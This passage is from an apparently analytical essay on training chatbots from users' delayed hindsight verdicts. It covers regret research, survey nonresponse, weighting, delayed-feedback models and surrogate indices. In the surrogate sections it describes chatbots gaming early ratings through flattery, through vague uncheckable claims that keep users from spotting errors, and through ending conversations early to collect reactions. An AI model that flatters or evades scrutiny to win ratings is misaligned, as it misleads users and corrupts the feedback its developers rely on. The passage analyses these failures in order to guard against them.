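People also do more to make peace with actions they can't repair, for instance by deciding that they learned a lot. *Investigating the conditional effects of action versus inaction decisions on regret* (May 2026) argues that this can start early: people who acted for a good reason and then suffer a temporary setback justify the decision to themselves and come to view it more favourably.

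People can keep imagining how a missed opportunity would have turned out. A woman who turned down a job can go on picturing it as perfect because she never saw the flaws she would have found by taking it. PsyPost's *New psychology research uncovers a hidden source of regret* (2022) describes research suggesting that people overestimate the second-best option they considered, even when they don't daydream about it.

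For example, suppose ten companies would suit a woman equally well, but her impression of each contains a random error with a standard deviation of one point. On average, the company she likes best will look about 1.5 points better than it is, and the runner-up about one point better. She joins the first and learns what it is really like, but she never learns this about the second, so she ends up thinking the second would have been about a point better when it would have been the same.

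Finally, the obstacles that stopped people from acting seem smaller over time. After ten years, a man may remember that he turned down a job abroad but not how worried he was about his mother's health that spring.

Repair is a real consequence of the choice, so advice that leads to fixable mistakes deserves some credit for that. But an imaginary office or a forgotten worry moves the label away from what the person would want if well informed. The forgotten worry is probably the easiest to correct, because if the man mentioned his mother to the chatbot, the developer can remind him in the survey.

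Coping may also reduce regrets about some values more than others. In six studies, *The ideal road not taken* (2018) found that people's most enduring regrets more often concern the person they wanted to be than the person they felt they ought to be. This is partly because people act sooner on failures of duty. A woman who moves away from a sick parent may feel guilty within days and start visiting every weekend, while one who stays may still wonder at sixty what her career could have been. *Repenting Hyperopia* makes a similar argument about consumers, who may regret indulgence at first and self-denial later. A system trained only on late judgments could learn to undervalue duty and restraint.

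### Hot and wistful regret

Kahneman doubted that old regrets about inaction are very painful. He distinguished hot regret, an immediate emotional reaction to a bad outcome, from wistful regret, a milder and partly pleasant sadness about what might have been. In his view, people may name a missed opportunity as their biggest regret without being much troubled by it.

Kahneman had argued that regretted inactions bring up wistful feelings such as nostalgia, while Gilovich and Medvec had argued that they bring up despair and misery. They ran three studies together, reported in *Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998), and found that regretted inactions brought up both kinds of feeling. Regretted actions mainly brought up hot emotions such as anger.

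A single question about regret can't distinguish wistfulness from despair. Two men who were advised to keep their office jobs might both rate their regret 5 out of 7, one because he enjoys imagining the life he might have had as a musician and the other because he thinks he has wasted his life. Only the second man's rating counts much against the advice. Researchers could instead ask whether people would change the decision if they could, and how much it still bothers them.

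The survey's designers also have to be careful about which alternatives it mentions. *What You See Is What You Regret* found in experiments that drawing attention to some of the options increased regret, and drawing attention to more of them weakened it. Asking the woman "Do you wish you had stayed in your old job?" may therefore produce more regret than listing several things she could have done.

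### Following up after a week or after ten years

Suppose a chatbot advises some users to change jobs and others to stay, and the two kinds of advice go wrong equally often and do equal harm. If Gilovich and Medvec are right, users surveyed after a week will tend to regret moving more than staying, and users surveyed after ten years will tend to regret staying more. Training on the early answers would make the chatbot too cautious, while training on the later ones would make it too adventurous.

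This is an inference from research on regret in general, and none of the studies above involved advice from AI. The follow-ups of chatbot users described earlier lasted about a month at most and didn't compare advice to act with advice to stay. Nobody can have tested the ten-year part of the prediction, because ChatGPT only came out in November 2022.

The effect could also be smaller or less consistent. Users who were miserable in their old jobs may regret staying from the start, like the coach after a defeat. Good outcomes may matter too, since Sepehrinia and colleagues found that participants expected both more joy and more regret from switching than from staying. If that carries over, early ratings would exaggerate both the successes and the failures of bold advice, and the net effect would depend on how often the advice succeeded.

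A rating can also change for reasons unrelated to the psychology of regret. If the woman in the running example raised her rating after a year because she had made friends in the new office, the job itself had improved. The drawbacks of a move often come early and the benefits late, so even an unbiased person would give a worse report after a week than after a year.

### Choosing when to ask

The simplest policy is to ask everyone after a fixed interval, such as three months after the conversation. This requires no information about what they did. But three months is a long time to wait before asking about a restaurant, and it is too soon to ask about a career move, since a user with a long notice period may not even have started the new job. The developer could set a different interval for each type of decision, but someone would still have to choose those intervals.

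Asking after an event, such as a completed purchase or the end of a probation period, ensures that the person has something to judge. BITE, the browser extension that asked for new ratings when a related email arrived, worked roughly this way. But inaction rarely produces an event. Declining a job, for example, produces no contract, first payslip or probation review for a system to detect. Event-based surveys will therefore collect many verdicts on advice to act and few on advice to hold back. One remedy is to survey people in pairs. When a payslip triggers a survey for someone who took a new job, the developer also surveys someone who asked about a similar offer at about the same time and declined it.

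The event that prompts the question can also determine the answer. If people are asked when they return a product or resign from a job, most of those who respond will be unhappy.

The third option is to ask repeatedly, say after a week, a year and ten years. This would show whether regret about moving fades and regret about staying grows. It costs more, and earlier answers may influence later ones. A developer could avoid that influence by assigning each user at random to one of the three dates. This would show how ratings change on average, but not how any one person's rating changes.

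Repeated measurement still doesn't tell the developer which chatbot to train. Suppose users with similar offers give these average ratings:

| Advice | After a week | After a year | After ten years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take the job | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Stay | 4 | 3.5 | 3 |

With equal weights, staying scores higher than taking the job, 3.5 to 3.3. If the developer drops the first week, taking the job scores higher, 4 to 3.25. Weighting each rating by the time it covers would also favour taking the job, since a week is a tiny part of ten years. More users would make the numbers in the table more precise, but the developer would still have to choose the weights.

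One might hope to choose weights that cancel the biases. Let d be how much better moving really is than staying. Suppose the early survey understates this by b and the late one overstates it by c. If the early survey gets weight w and the late one 1 − w, the combined estimate is

w(d − b) + (1 − w)(d + c) = d − wb + (1 − w)c,

which equals d when w = c / (b + c). With b at 0.6 stars and c at 0.2, the early survey should get a quarter of the weight. But to measure b and c, the developer would need to know d already. The studies in Ithaca and Chicago can't supply them either, because they recorded which regret was worse and not by how much.

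The formula also assumes that both surveys measure the same d. A woman may care less about salary and more about free time at 45 than she did at 35, so her two ratings can differ even if neither contains an error. Choosing w then means deciding how much authority each rating has.

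## Who does not answer, and how far can that be corrected?

Most people won't answer a developer's survey, whenever it is sent. Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues (2020) report in *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* that users of a large recommender system at Google answered only about 2% of satisfaction surveys. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* (2019) gives a rate of about 0.6% for a survey inside another product. Even people who have agreed to take part in research may not respond. POPROX, a research platform that emails its subscribers a personalised selection of news every day, sent them a short survey each week. Higley, Burke and colleagues (2025), in *What News Recommendation Research Did (But Mostly Didn't) Teach Us*, describe very low engagement with the survey and are considering paying people to respond.

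A low response rate does little harm if the people who don't respond would have given much the same answers as those who do. The National Research Council's *Nonresponse Bias* (2013) cites a compilation of 59 studies in which the nonresponse rate had very little correlation with the size of the error. People's reasons for not responding matter more than the rate.

### Three reasons for a missing answer

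*Inference and Missing Data* (Rubin, 1976) worked out when an analyst can safely ignore the process that makes data missing. Statisticians now distinguish three cases: missing completely at random (MCAR), missing at random (MAR) and missing not at random (MNAR). *Concepts of MCAR, MAR and MNAR* explains these terms.

Answers are missing completely at random if everyone's answer is equally likely to be missing, for example when a server fault deletes a random tenth of the surveys. The developer then has fewer answers, but they are still representative.

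Answers are confusingly called "missing at random" if the chance of getting one depends only on things the developer has recorded. Suppose people over 50 answer more often and regret career moves less, but among people of the same age, those with regrets are as likely to answer as those without. The raw average then understates regret, but the developer can correct it using people's recorded ages.

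Answers are missing not at random if the chance that an answer is missing still depends on the answer itself after accounting for everything on record. The woman who took the new job may delete the survey because she regrets the move and doesn't want to think about it. A developer can't tell this case from the previous one using the data, because distinguishing them would require the missing answers.

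### How wrong can the average be?

Let y be 1 for a user who regrets following the advice and 0 for one who doesn't, and let p be that user's probability of answering. The average among people who answer then differs from the true average by approximately

Bias ≈ Cov(p, y) / p̄,

where p̄ is the average probability of answering. The covariance is the average of p × y minus the product of the two averages.

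Suppose 1,000 people follow a chatbot's advice and 300 of them regret it. If 10% of those 300 answer the survey and 30% of the other 700 do, there are 30 answers with regret and 210 without. The survey then shows 12.5% regret, when the true rate is 30%. In the formula, p̄ is 0.24 and the covariance is 0.03 − 0.24 × 0.3 = −0.042. Dividing the covariance by p̄ gives −0.175, which means the survey's figure is 17.5 percentage points too low. The number of users doesn't appear in the formula, so a larger survey wouldn't reduce the error.

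Without assumptions about the 760 people who did not answer, the developer knows only that the true share of people with regrets is between 3%, if none of the 760 has regrets, and 79%, if all of them do. The width of this range always equals the share of people who do not answer, so at Google's response rate it would be 98 percentage points.

Training doesn't necessarily need the right average, however. It needs to rank kinds of advice correctly, and for that the developer can look at odds:

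observed odds of regret = true odds × (response rate with regret / response rate without).

Here the true odds are 3 to 7, and multiplying by a third gives 1 to 7, which is the survey's 12.5%. If the ratio of response rates is the same for all advice, the survey understates regret about each piece of advice but still ranks the advice correctly. If the ratio varies, the ranking can be wrong. Suppose 40% of people regret moving abroad for a job, and those with regrets answer a third as often as the others. The survey shows 18%. If 30% regret changing jobs locally and everyone in that group is equally likely to answer, the survey shows 30%, and the reward model learns to score advice to move abroad higher.

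### Who goes silent?

People whom an AI product has harmed or disappointed may stop using it, and a survey shown inside the app will then never reach them. *Scalable Online Survey Framework* describes a milder form of this problem, in which the most active users were the most likely to receive the survey.

Satisfied people may also not bother to answer. *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) puts the share of chatbot interactions that receive explicit feedback at 0.5% to 5%, and argues that unhappy users are overrepresented among those who respond. In one deployment it cites, 34% of the feedback was positive, but the corrected estimate was that 83% of interactions were satisfactory.

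Christakopoulou and colleagues found the opposite at Google, where response rates rose with satisfaction. The difference may come from how the companies ask. Users have to think of pressing thumbs-down themselves, and annoyance gives them a reason to, whereas a survey appears on its own and people who like the product may be more willing to answer it. A developer can't assume that its feedback is too harsh just because another developer's was.

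People who never noticed an error pose a separate problem. If a chatbot fails to mention that the woman will lose part of her pension by moving, she may answer the survey and report no regret. Getting more people like her to respond would make the data more complete but not more accurate. The same applies to the Claude users who still believed something false when they rated their conversations.

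Randomly assigning users to two chatbots doesn't correct for those who don't answer. *User Sentiment as a Success Metric* (2019) points out that responses remain optional in a randomised test, so the two groups can lose different people. Suppose 30% of each chatbot's users regret its advice, and 30% of the users without regrets answer each survey. If 10% of the first chatbot's disappointed users answer, but the second puts off so many that only 5% do, the surveys will show 12.5% regret for the first and 6.7% for the second. The developer will probably choose the second.

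### Weighting the answers

The usual correction weights each answer by one divided by the person's estimated probability of answering. If one in fifteen people in a group answers, each answer from that group counts as fifteen.

Suppose the developer knows which of the 1,000 people still use the chatbot, and that this fully explains who answers. Among those who stopped, one in fifteen answers, and among those who stayed, two in five do, whether or not they have regrets:

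| | People | Answers | Answers with regret | Weight | Estimated people with regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped using it | 480 | 32 | 18 | 15 | 270 |
| Still use it | 520 | 208 | 12 | 2.5 | 30 |

The weighted total is 300 people, or 30%, which is correct.

Now suppose the developer has recorded only whether people use a phone or a laptop. Each group contains 150 people with regrets, of whom 15 answer, and 350 without, of whom 105 answer. Both groups have a response rate of 24%, so every answer gets the same weight and the estimate stays at 12.5%. This failure is easy to miss even with R-indicators, which some survey researchers use to measure how much the probability of responding varies with recorded traits. The survey would get a perfect score because the response rate is the same for both devices.

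The National Research Council describes a 2005 American survey on adult education in which women were more likely to respond than men, and weighting by sex resolved the problem. It also describes surveys of volunteering, which overstate how many people volunteer because volunteers are more willing to answer surveys. Volunteers are more willing even within demographic groups, so the usual weights can't correct the overstatement.

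A Norwegian survey allows an unusually good test of weighting because official records showed the jobs and earnings of everyone, including people who did not respond. In April 2020 Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults to answer questions about work during the pandemic, and about 47% of those invited online completed the survey. Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) found in *Selection in Surveys* that people who took part without being offered payment had earned 18% more before the lockdown than the population as a whole. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status left substantial errors and made some worse. Among people offered the highest payments, the survey overstated the share who had lost their jobs by 2.1 percentage points before weighting and 4.6 points after.

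Weighting also makes estimates less precise, even when it works. In the example with people who stopped using the chatbot, the 240 weighted answers contain about as much information as 118 unweighted ones, because 32 people determine most of the result. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) identifies this variance and the need for accurate response probabilities as the method's main weaknesses.

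A common remedy is to cap the weights, but that brings back some of the bias. With a cap of 5, the estimate in the example falls from 30% to 17.6%. Christakopoulou and colleagues cap theirs quite tightly, by limiting the predicted response rates to the range between their 25th and 75th percentiles.

Like Meta, Google and TikTok have tried weighting survey answers in their recommender systems. Google's version improved predictions for people who seldom respond, but the researchers could check this only against answers from people who did respond. More persuasively, a live experiment found fewer signs of dissatisfaction, especially among users who rarely answered surveys. TikTok's *USM* (Yu, Wen and colleagues, 2024) predicts who will submit a survey partly from how many they have submitted before. After TikTok launched its survey model, reports of videos fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.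 These results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much the weighting contributed.

### Filling in the missing answers

Imputation means predicting what the silent people would have said, using a model trained on the people who answered. If 18 of the 32 respondents who stopped using the chatbot have regrets, the model predicts that 56% of the 448 silent people who stopped do too, or 252 people. The same calculation predicts regret for 18 of the 312 silent people who still use it. Adding the 30 who reported regret gives 300 again. If the developer knows only people's devices, the model predicts a regret rate of 12.5% for everyone, so imputation fails here in the same way as weighting.

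One advantage of hindsight surveys is that the developer often has an earlier rating from people who later drop out, and can use it for weighting or imputation. This helps if the people who drop out are mainly those who disliked the advice from the start, but much less if they rated the advice highly, took a job on the strength of it, and dropped out because of what happened there.

A developer might also ask a language model to read the conversation and guess the missing verdict. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) reports that models given users' feedback resolved 9% to 32% more cases than models without it, yet AI judges comparing the answers often preferred the ones written without feedback. The judges tended to go wrong on cases that a model couldn't improve on its own. An AI judge used in place of users who don't answer could therefore miss problems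 that only users notice.

### Modelling the decision to answer

Selection models allow for the possibility that regret affects whether people answer. They need a variable that changes the chance of answering but not the answer itself, such as a randomly assigned payment.

Suppose a developer offers a random half of users a small payment. Without payment, 24% answer and 12.5% of them have regrets. With payment, 40% answer and 20% of them have regrets. Since the two halves are otherwise alike, the difference already proves that silence is distorting the survey. The developer can also work out the rate of regret among people who answer only if paid:

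(0.40 × 0.20 − 0.24 × 0.125) / (0.40 − 0.24) = 31%.

The remaining 60% have still not answered, so the developer has to extrapolate to include them. If regret keeps rising in a straight line as people become less willing to answer, 67% of this group have regrets and the overall figure is 48%. But if the true overall figure is 30%, as before, only 37% of this group have regrets. Everything the developer has observed is consistent with both possibilities.

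Dutz and colleagues found errors of this size in practice. Norway's statistics agency had randomly offered some people up to a 10% chance of winning a prepaid card worth about $110. Before the lockdown, 57% of the population had a job. Allowing for every possible answer from people who did not respond gave a range of 30% to 83%. A linear model gave an estimate of 77%, and the economist James Heckman's standard selection model gave 83%.

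Payment raised participation from 45.7% to about 52% but made the sample less representative. The survey overstated employment by about 6 points among people offered nothing and by nearly 11 among those offered the most. Dutz and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of nonrespondents. Some saw the invitation and declined, perhaps because they were busy at work, and money persuaded more of them to take part. Others never noticed the invitation, and reminders reached more of them. People who responded after a late reminder were less likely to have jobs than early respondents, while those attracted by payment were more likely to. A model that treats the two kinds separately produced more accurate estimates.

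Why people don't answer probably matters for chatbot surveys too. A user who is thriving in a demanding new job may ignore the survey for lack of time, while one who gave up on the chatbot may never see it. *A Nonresponse Bias Correction using Nonrandom Followup* (2024) proposes a cheaper method, which extrapolates from early and late respondents to people who never answer. It would work best if the people who never answer resemble the late respondents more than the early ones, which is hard to check.

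The developer can also assume how much regret affects the chance of answering. If it correctly assumes that people with regrets answer a third as often as others, it can multiply the odds of regret in the survey by three and recover the true rate of 30%. But the estimate depends heavily on that assumption, and would be 22% if the developer assumed half as often or 42% if it assumed a fifth as often.

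Morandi and Viswanathan tested a more elaborate version on public data in which GPT-4 had scored every answer. They counted 62% of the answers as good, then simulated users who were up to ten times as likely to respond to a bad answer as to a good one. The share of good answers was 26% in the raw feedback and 38% after weighting by topic. A model using plausible assumptions about response rates gave an estimate of 55%, with a range of 38% to 72%.

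This is a clear improvement, but the model's assumptions suited the simulation used to test it. The model assumed a typical response rate of 7% for good answers, which was also the average rate in the simulation. When satisfaction had no effect on who responded, the model was off by 12.5 percentage points, while weighting by topic was off by only 0.2. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that operators can get the necessary response rates from any feedback channel. But an operator sees only how many thumbs-downs arrive, and that number could be high because many users are unhappy or because unhappy users are especially likely to complain.

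### Paying some of the silent to answer

A developer can avoid most of these assumptions by following up a random sample of people who didn't answer and trying much harder to reach them. In the original example, it could pick 76 of the 760 silent people, phone them and pay each one $20, for a total of $1,520. If they all respond, about 27 will report regret. Since each of them represents ten silent people, the estimate is

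(30 + 10 × 27) / 1,000 = 30%.

With only 76 people, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way, but that is still much narrower than a range of 3% to 79%. The developer can use the same weights in training, counting each follow-up answer ten times, and it knows the weights are right because it chose the sample itself.

This works only if nearly everyone in the follow-up responds. If half of the 76 refuse and 13 of the others report regret, the possible range is 16% to 54% before allowing for sampling error. The National Research Council also stresses that follow-ups need high response rates, and warns that they tend to be expensive. The Norwegian results suggest that a small chance of winning a prize isn't enough. The UK trial of personal advice kept about 95% of its paid participants for two to three weeks, so high rates are achievable, although those people had agreed from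 the beginning to take part. Someone who deleted the app in disgust will be harder to persuade, and the developer may no longer be able to contact them.

A follow-up of 76 people can correct one average, but a reward model has to learn which advice people regret in many different situations, which would require following up with thousands of people. A cheaper option is to use small follow-ups to check whether the ratio of response rates differs between, say, career advice and medical advice, and to follow up with more people where it does.

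### When training drives people away

So far the population has stayed fixed, but a system that learns from biased labels can also change who is left to provide the next ones. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, study this with a simple model. For each group of users,

users next round = users this round × share who stay + new users,

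and the share who stay falls as the system serves the group worse. The developer retrains the system each round on whoever is there.

Suppose a chatbot starts with 505 users suited to bold career advice and 495 suited to cautious advice, and 100 new users of each kind join every year. The developer trains it to give everyone the advice that suits the majority, which is bold advice. If 90% of the users suited to bold advice stay each year and 50% of the others do, the first group makes up 61% of all users after one year and 73% after three. Its share eventually approaches 83%, with 1,000 users in that group and 200 in the other.

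The proportion of users who like the advice rises in the same way, although the advice hasn't changed since the first year and still doesn't suit half of new users. This happens even if every current user answers the survey. If dissatisfied users are also less likely to answer before they leave, the results will look even better.

Most systems can compromise between groups or adapt to each user, which makes such a split less likely. But Hashimoto and colleagues prove that minimising average error can move a system away from equal treatment even when it starts there. In one of their simulations, two groups of equal size began with similarly accurate service. Chance then left one group with slightly fewer users, retraining favoured the larger group, and after 500 rounds the smaller group supplied almost no data. *Group Retention when Using Machine Learning in Sequential Decision Making* (2019)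 proves a similar result, in which one group becomes steadily more likely to stay and another more likely to leave.

Hashimoto and colleagues propose giving more weight in training to the people the system serves worst, without needing to know which group they belong to. In a test with a text autocomplete tool, this made minority users more satisfied. But the method needs data from those people, so it can't correct for someone who has left and never answers a survey. The method's guarantee also depends on the smallest group never falling below a known share of users.

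A developer can reduce the problem by choosing, on the day of the conversation, whom to survey later, and then contacting those people whether or not they still use the product. In the example, a survey of everyone still using the chatbot would eventually find that the advice suits 83% of them. A survey of each year's 200 newcomers, including those who had since left, would find that it suits 50%.

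## How can a system learn from verdicts that arrive weeks later?

Even if every user eventually answers, a developer may have to train the next chatbot before the answers arrive. The woman who took the new job may not know for months whether she regrets it. By then she may have had thirty more conversations with the chatbot about work, and nobody can easily tell which conversations made a difference. The developer may also have replaced the chatbot that advised her.

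If a developer releases a new model every two weeks, a verdict that takes 60 days to arrive is about a model roughly four releases old, although a new release doesn't always replace the last one.

An old verdict can still be useful, because a reward model learns from a question, an answer and a rating, whichever chatbot wrote the answer. If people regret following a chatbot's advice to resign before they had a written offer, that counts against the same advice from a newer chatbot. Old verdicts are weaker evidence about kinds of advice that the older chatbot never gave.

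Simulated hindsight avoids the wait by predicting the consequences. The methods below use real outcomes, or early signs of them.

### Does silence mean "no" or "not yet"?

Online advertisers have a similar problem, because someone who clicks on an advertisement today may buy the product next week. *Capturing Delayed Feedback in Conversion Rate Prediction via Elapsed-Time Sampling* describes the choice between training on fresh data and waiting a long time for accurate labels. Some systems label everyone a non-buyer at first and add a corrected copy of the record if the person later buys.

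*Modeling delayed feedback in display advertising* (Chapelle, 2014) proposed a better method for purchases that can take up to a month. The method estimates both the probability that someone will ever buy and how long buyers take. Someone who has bought nothing after an hour may still be undecided, but after two months they have probably decided against buying.

The same model could be applied to regret. Suppose a share p of the people who follow some advice will eventually report regretting it, after m days on average. In Chapelle's model the delays follow an exponential distribution, so a person who will report regret has not yet done so after t days with probability e^(−t/m). The probability that someone who is still silent will report regret later is therefore

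p × e^(−t/m) / (1 − p + p × e^(−t/m)).

For 1,000 people, with p at 30% and m at 30 days, this gives:

| Days since the advice | Regrets reported so far | Chance that a silent person will report regret later |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 30% |
| 10 | 85 | 23% |
| 30 | 190 | 14% |
| 90 | 285 | 2% |

A developer who counted silence after 30 days as satisfaction would estimate the regret rate at 19%. The model predicts that about 110 of the 810 silent people will report regret later, which brings the total back to 300.

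The developer doesn't know p and m in advance. *A Nonparametric Delayed Feedback Model for Conversion Rate Prediction* (Yoshikawa and Imai, 2018) explains how an algorithm can learn the chance of a purchase and the delay together. The algorithm starts with a guess, calculates the probability that each person who hasn't bought yet will buy later, refits the model using those probabilities, and repeats until the estimates settle.

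The correction matters most when delays differ. Suppose 30% of people eventually regret a chatbot's restaurant advice and 30% regret its career advice, but the average delay before they report it is 3 days for restaurants and 90 for careers. After 30 days, the developer has reports of regret from almost 30% of the people who got restaurant advice but only 8.5% of those who got career advice. Without a correction, the reward model would learn that people are much less likely to regret career advice. *Dual Learning Algorithm for Delayed Conversions* (2019) identifies the same bias in advertising.

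However, early data alone can't reliably distinguish a few quick regrets from many slow ones. If only 15% of people will regret the advice, after 12 days on average, about 85 of them will also have said so by day 10. At day 5 the two scenarios differ by about five reports, 46 compared with 51, which could easily be chance. The developer therefore needs some cases it has followed for much longer.

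Real delays also rarely follow an exponential curve, which assumes that reports are most frequent at the start. Yoshikawa and Imai let the data determine the curve's shape and predicted purchases better. Badanidiyuru Varadaraja, Evdokimov and colleagues at Google note in *Handling many conversions per click in modeling delayed feedback* (2021) that delays differ between advertisers, sometimes last very long and can change over time. Someone who has to work three months' notice before starting a new job can't regret the new office until she gets there, so her silence before then is no evidence either way. The model also treats permanent silence as a "no", which suits purchases but not surveys that many people never answer.

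### Predicting the verdict from early signals

A developer can also use a surrogate, an early measurement that predicts the later outcome. Doctors may use tumour size this way when they can't wait to see how long patients survive. For career advice, surrogates could include a rating after a week, whether the person has started the job, and whether they are already looking for another.

Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, combine several early signals into one prediction:

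Surrogate index = average later outcome among people with the same early signals and background.

The developer estimates this average from older data that include the later outcome. It then runs a short experiment with two chatbots and compares the average index of their users. The difference equals the effect on the later outcome if three conditions hold. First, users must be assigned to the chatbots at random, or effectively at random. Second, the early signals must capture all of the chatbot's effect on the outcome, so that among people with the same signals and background, knowing which chatbot they used doesn't help predict the outcome. The statistician Ross Prentice proposed this condition in 1989. Third, the early signals must predict the outcome in the same way in the old data and the new experiment.

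Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job-training programme in California. They set aside the long-term results from the Riverside site and predicted them using data from three other sites. Employment in the first six quarters was enough to estimate the programme's effect on average employment over nine years, with standard errors 35% smaller than those of an estimate from the actual nine-year data. The estimate can be more precise because the prediction leaves out later changes in employment unrelated to the programme.

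This is encouraging for career advice, but the result may not carry over, because employment in the first six quarters is part of employment over nine years, while a rating after a week isn't part of a verdict after a year. Optimistic people may also rate the advice highly and later be glad they took it, whatever the chatbot said. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that unrecorded traits like this lead developers to overestimate long-term effects. Athey and colleagues show that their conditions can't be tested together until someone collects the later outcomes in the experiment.

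### How training breaks a good surrogate

Suppose that half of an old chatbot's users give its advice a high rating after a day, and the other half give it a low rating. A year later, 20% of the first group regret following the advice, compared with 60% of the second. Overall, 40% have regrets, and the early rating is a useful surrogate for later regret.

The developer now trains a new chatbot to raise the early rating, and it gives the same advice with more flattery. Of every 1,000 users, 300 who would have given a low rating now give a high one, but what happens to them afterwards doesn't change.

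| | Old chatbot | Flattering chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Users who give a high rating | 50% | 80% |
| Regret among users who give a high rating | 20% | 35% |
| Regret among users who give a low rating | 60% | 60% |
| Regret predicted from the old data | 40% | 28% |
| Actual regret | 40% | 40% |

The surrogate predicts that regret will fall by 12 percentage points, but regret doesn't fall at all. High ratings used to indicate good advice, but now many of them indicate flattery. This violates Prentice's condition, because among users who give high ratings, those who used the new chatbot are more likely to have regrets. If flattery also made people follow bad advice more often, regret would rise while the surrogate improved, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

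In a similar example from Athey and colleagues, clicks may predict purchases well when advertisements are informative, but clickbait draws clicks from people with no interest in the product. The researchers suggest adding another signal, such as time spent on the seller's website. A chatbot developer could add whether the user later discovered a factual error. This would help unless the chatbot also learned to keep users from discovering errors, for instance by making claims too vague to check.

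*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes a live test of this kind of training. The researchers trained chatbots to produce answers that would get more "Love" reactions from users. As they gave this signal more weight, reactions rose and the chatbot's tone became more bubbly. The version trained with the most weight on reactions also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people tend to leave hearts when they say goodbye. Reactions were no longer a good measure of whether the chatbot was helping.

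Early signals are nevertheless often reliable in ordinary product tests. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Most of the experts thought short-run and long-run effects rarely point in opposite directions. In 200 tests at Netflix, the two-week and two-month results would have led to the same launch decision 95% of the time.

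But the exceptions include changes to content quality, which are probably the closest comparison for advice. When Facebook sent people only their most relevant notifications, they spent less time on the platform at first, but more after a year. When Bing deliberately made its search results worse, people first searched more to complete the same task, then gradually came back less often.

The workshop's participants also mostly compared early and late versions of the same business metric. One of them described how a sound surrogate can fail when a team starts optimizing for it. If activity after 7 days has predicted activity after 60 days, a team can send everyone a notification every seventh day, which raises 7-day activity but may do little for 60-day activity. A chatbot can arrive at similar tricks without anyone thinking of them, because training tries out many answers and reinforces whichever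 ones score well.

### What Spotify learned from the first few days

*Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) gives the best evidence that early signals can speed up learning from a delayed outcome. Spotify wanted to recommend podcasts that people would keep listening to, which it measured by the number of days a person listened in the 60 days after discovering a show. For a newly released show, that number is unavailable for two months. This is a bandit problem, in which a system learns only about the options it tries.

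Their model uses both early signals and the final one. It starts with a forecast based on older shows, including how listening on each day predicts listening on later days, and updates the forecast and its uncertainty every day. Suppose listeners average three days per show, and in the past, shows that were 0.2 days ahead after ten days usually finished 0.6 days ahead. A new show with that early lead gets a forecast of 3.6 days if it has many listeners, or 3.3 if it has so few that half of such a lead is typically luck. Observed listening gradually replaces the forecast as the remaining days pass.

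In simulations using real listening data, this method did almost as well as a system that saw all 60 days immediately. A system that used only whether people came back on the second day did much worse. So did one that waited for the full 60 days, until those results came in. When new shows kept replacing old ones, waiting never helped, because many shows were gone by the time their results arrived. A developer that replaced its chatbot every few weeks would have a similar problem.

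The early signals helped only because the model had learned from complete 60-day records of older shows. Without that history, it did about as badly as the system that waited.

Spotify then ran a two-month live test involving hundreds of millions of users. Both versions ranked each show by the chance that a user would try it, multiplied by the number of days the user was expected to listen afterwards. The control estimated the number of days only from people who had discovered a show at least 60 days earlier, and gave new shows a default value. The other version used the daily updates.

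| Change per recommendation seen | Recently released shows | All shows |
|---|---|---|
| People who tried the show | Nearly 30% more | Slightly fewer |
| Days of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | 7% more |
| Minutes of listening over 60 days | Over 50% more | Over 10% more |

These are very large gains for a recommender system, and Spotify adopted the method. The two versions recommended new shows about equally often, so the gains came from picking better shows or matching them to people better.

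The result is less relevant to chatbots for two reasons. Each early day of listening counts towards the 60-day total, and Spotify recorded it without asking anyone. More importantly, the system could only choose among podcasts that other people had made. It couldn't rewrite a podcast so that people returned on the second day but later lost interest, whereas training changes a chatbot's answers. The test therefore supports using early signals to choose among existing options more than it supports training a chatbot to maximise them.

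### Which conversation deserves the credit?

If a person clicked on a recommended show and listened, Spotify credited the recommendation with their next 60 days of listening to that show. It gave no credit if they found the show later by another route. A career decision has no click to link it to a particular conversation. The woman may have talked to the chatbot five times, and also to her husband and a recruiter.

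Anderson and colleagues describe this as a credit-assignment problem, in which feedback becomes rarer and noisier as the outcome gets further away. One of their suggestions is a value model, which predicts the eventual outcome from an unfinished series of conversations. The developer can then credit each conversation with the change in the prediction:

Credit = predicted chance of a good outcome afterwards − predicted chance before.

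Suppose the first prediction is a 50% chance that the woman will be glad about her decision. Three conversations move the prediction in turn to 60%, 55% and 70%, so they get credits of 10, −5 and 15 points. If she is glad a year later, the remaining 30 points go to whatever happened after the last conversation. The credits add up to 50 points, the difference between the first prediction and the outcome.

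This gives the chatbot feedback long before the year is over. If the value model scores flattery as progress, the final step corrects the total, because a 70% prediction followed by regret produces a credit of −70. But a developer that trains on the first three credits and releases a new model before the outcome arrives never makes that correction. The predictions also don't show what caused the outcome, so a conversation in which she mentions a pay rise may get credit for it.

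A developer can test whether a new chatbot changes users' later verdicts by running a holdout experiment, which keeps a random group of users on the old chatbot and compares their verdicts with everyone else's. This measures the combined effect of all the conversations, so the developer doesn't have to work out how much each one contributed. If 40% of one group and 38% of the other had regrets, the developer would need about 9,300 answers from each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

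Holdouts are difficult to run for a year. Sigerson and colleagues point out that companies often keep changing a product during a long experiment, so the result reflects a series of changes. People kept on an outdated chatbot may also get worse help. A developer could instead randomise only the conversation about the job offer, let everyone move to newer models afterwards, and ask about the decision a year later. Later conversations would add noise, but the average difference between the groups would still be due to the first conversation and its consequences.

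### Training on late verdicts or auditing with them

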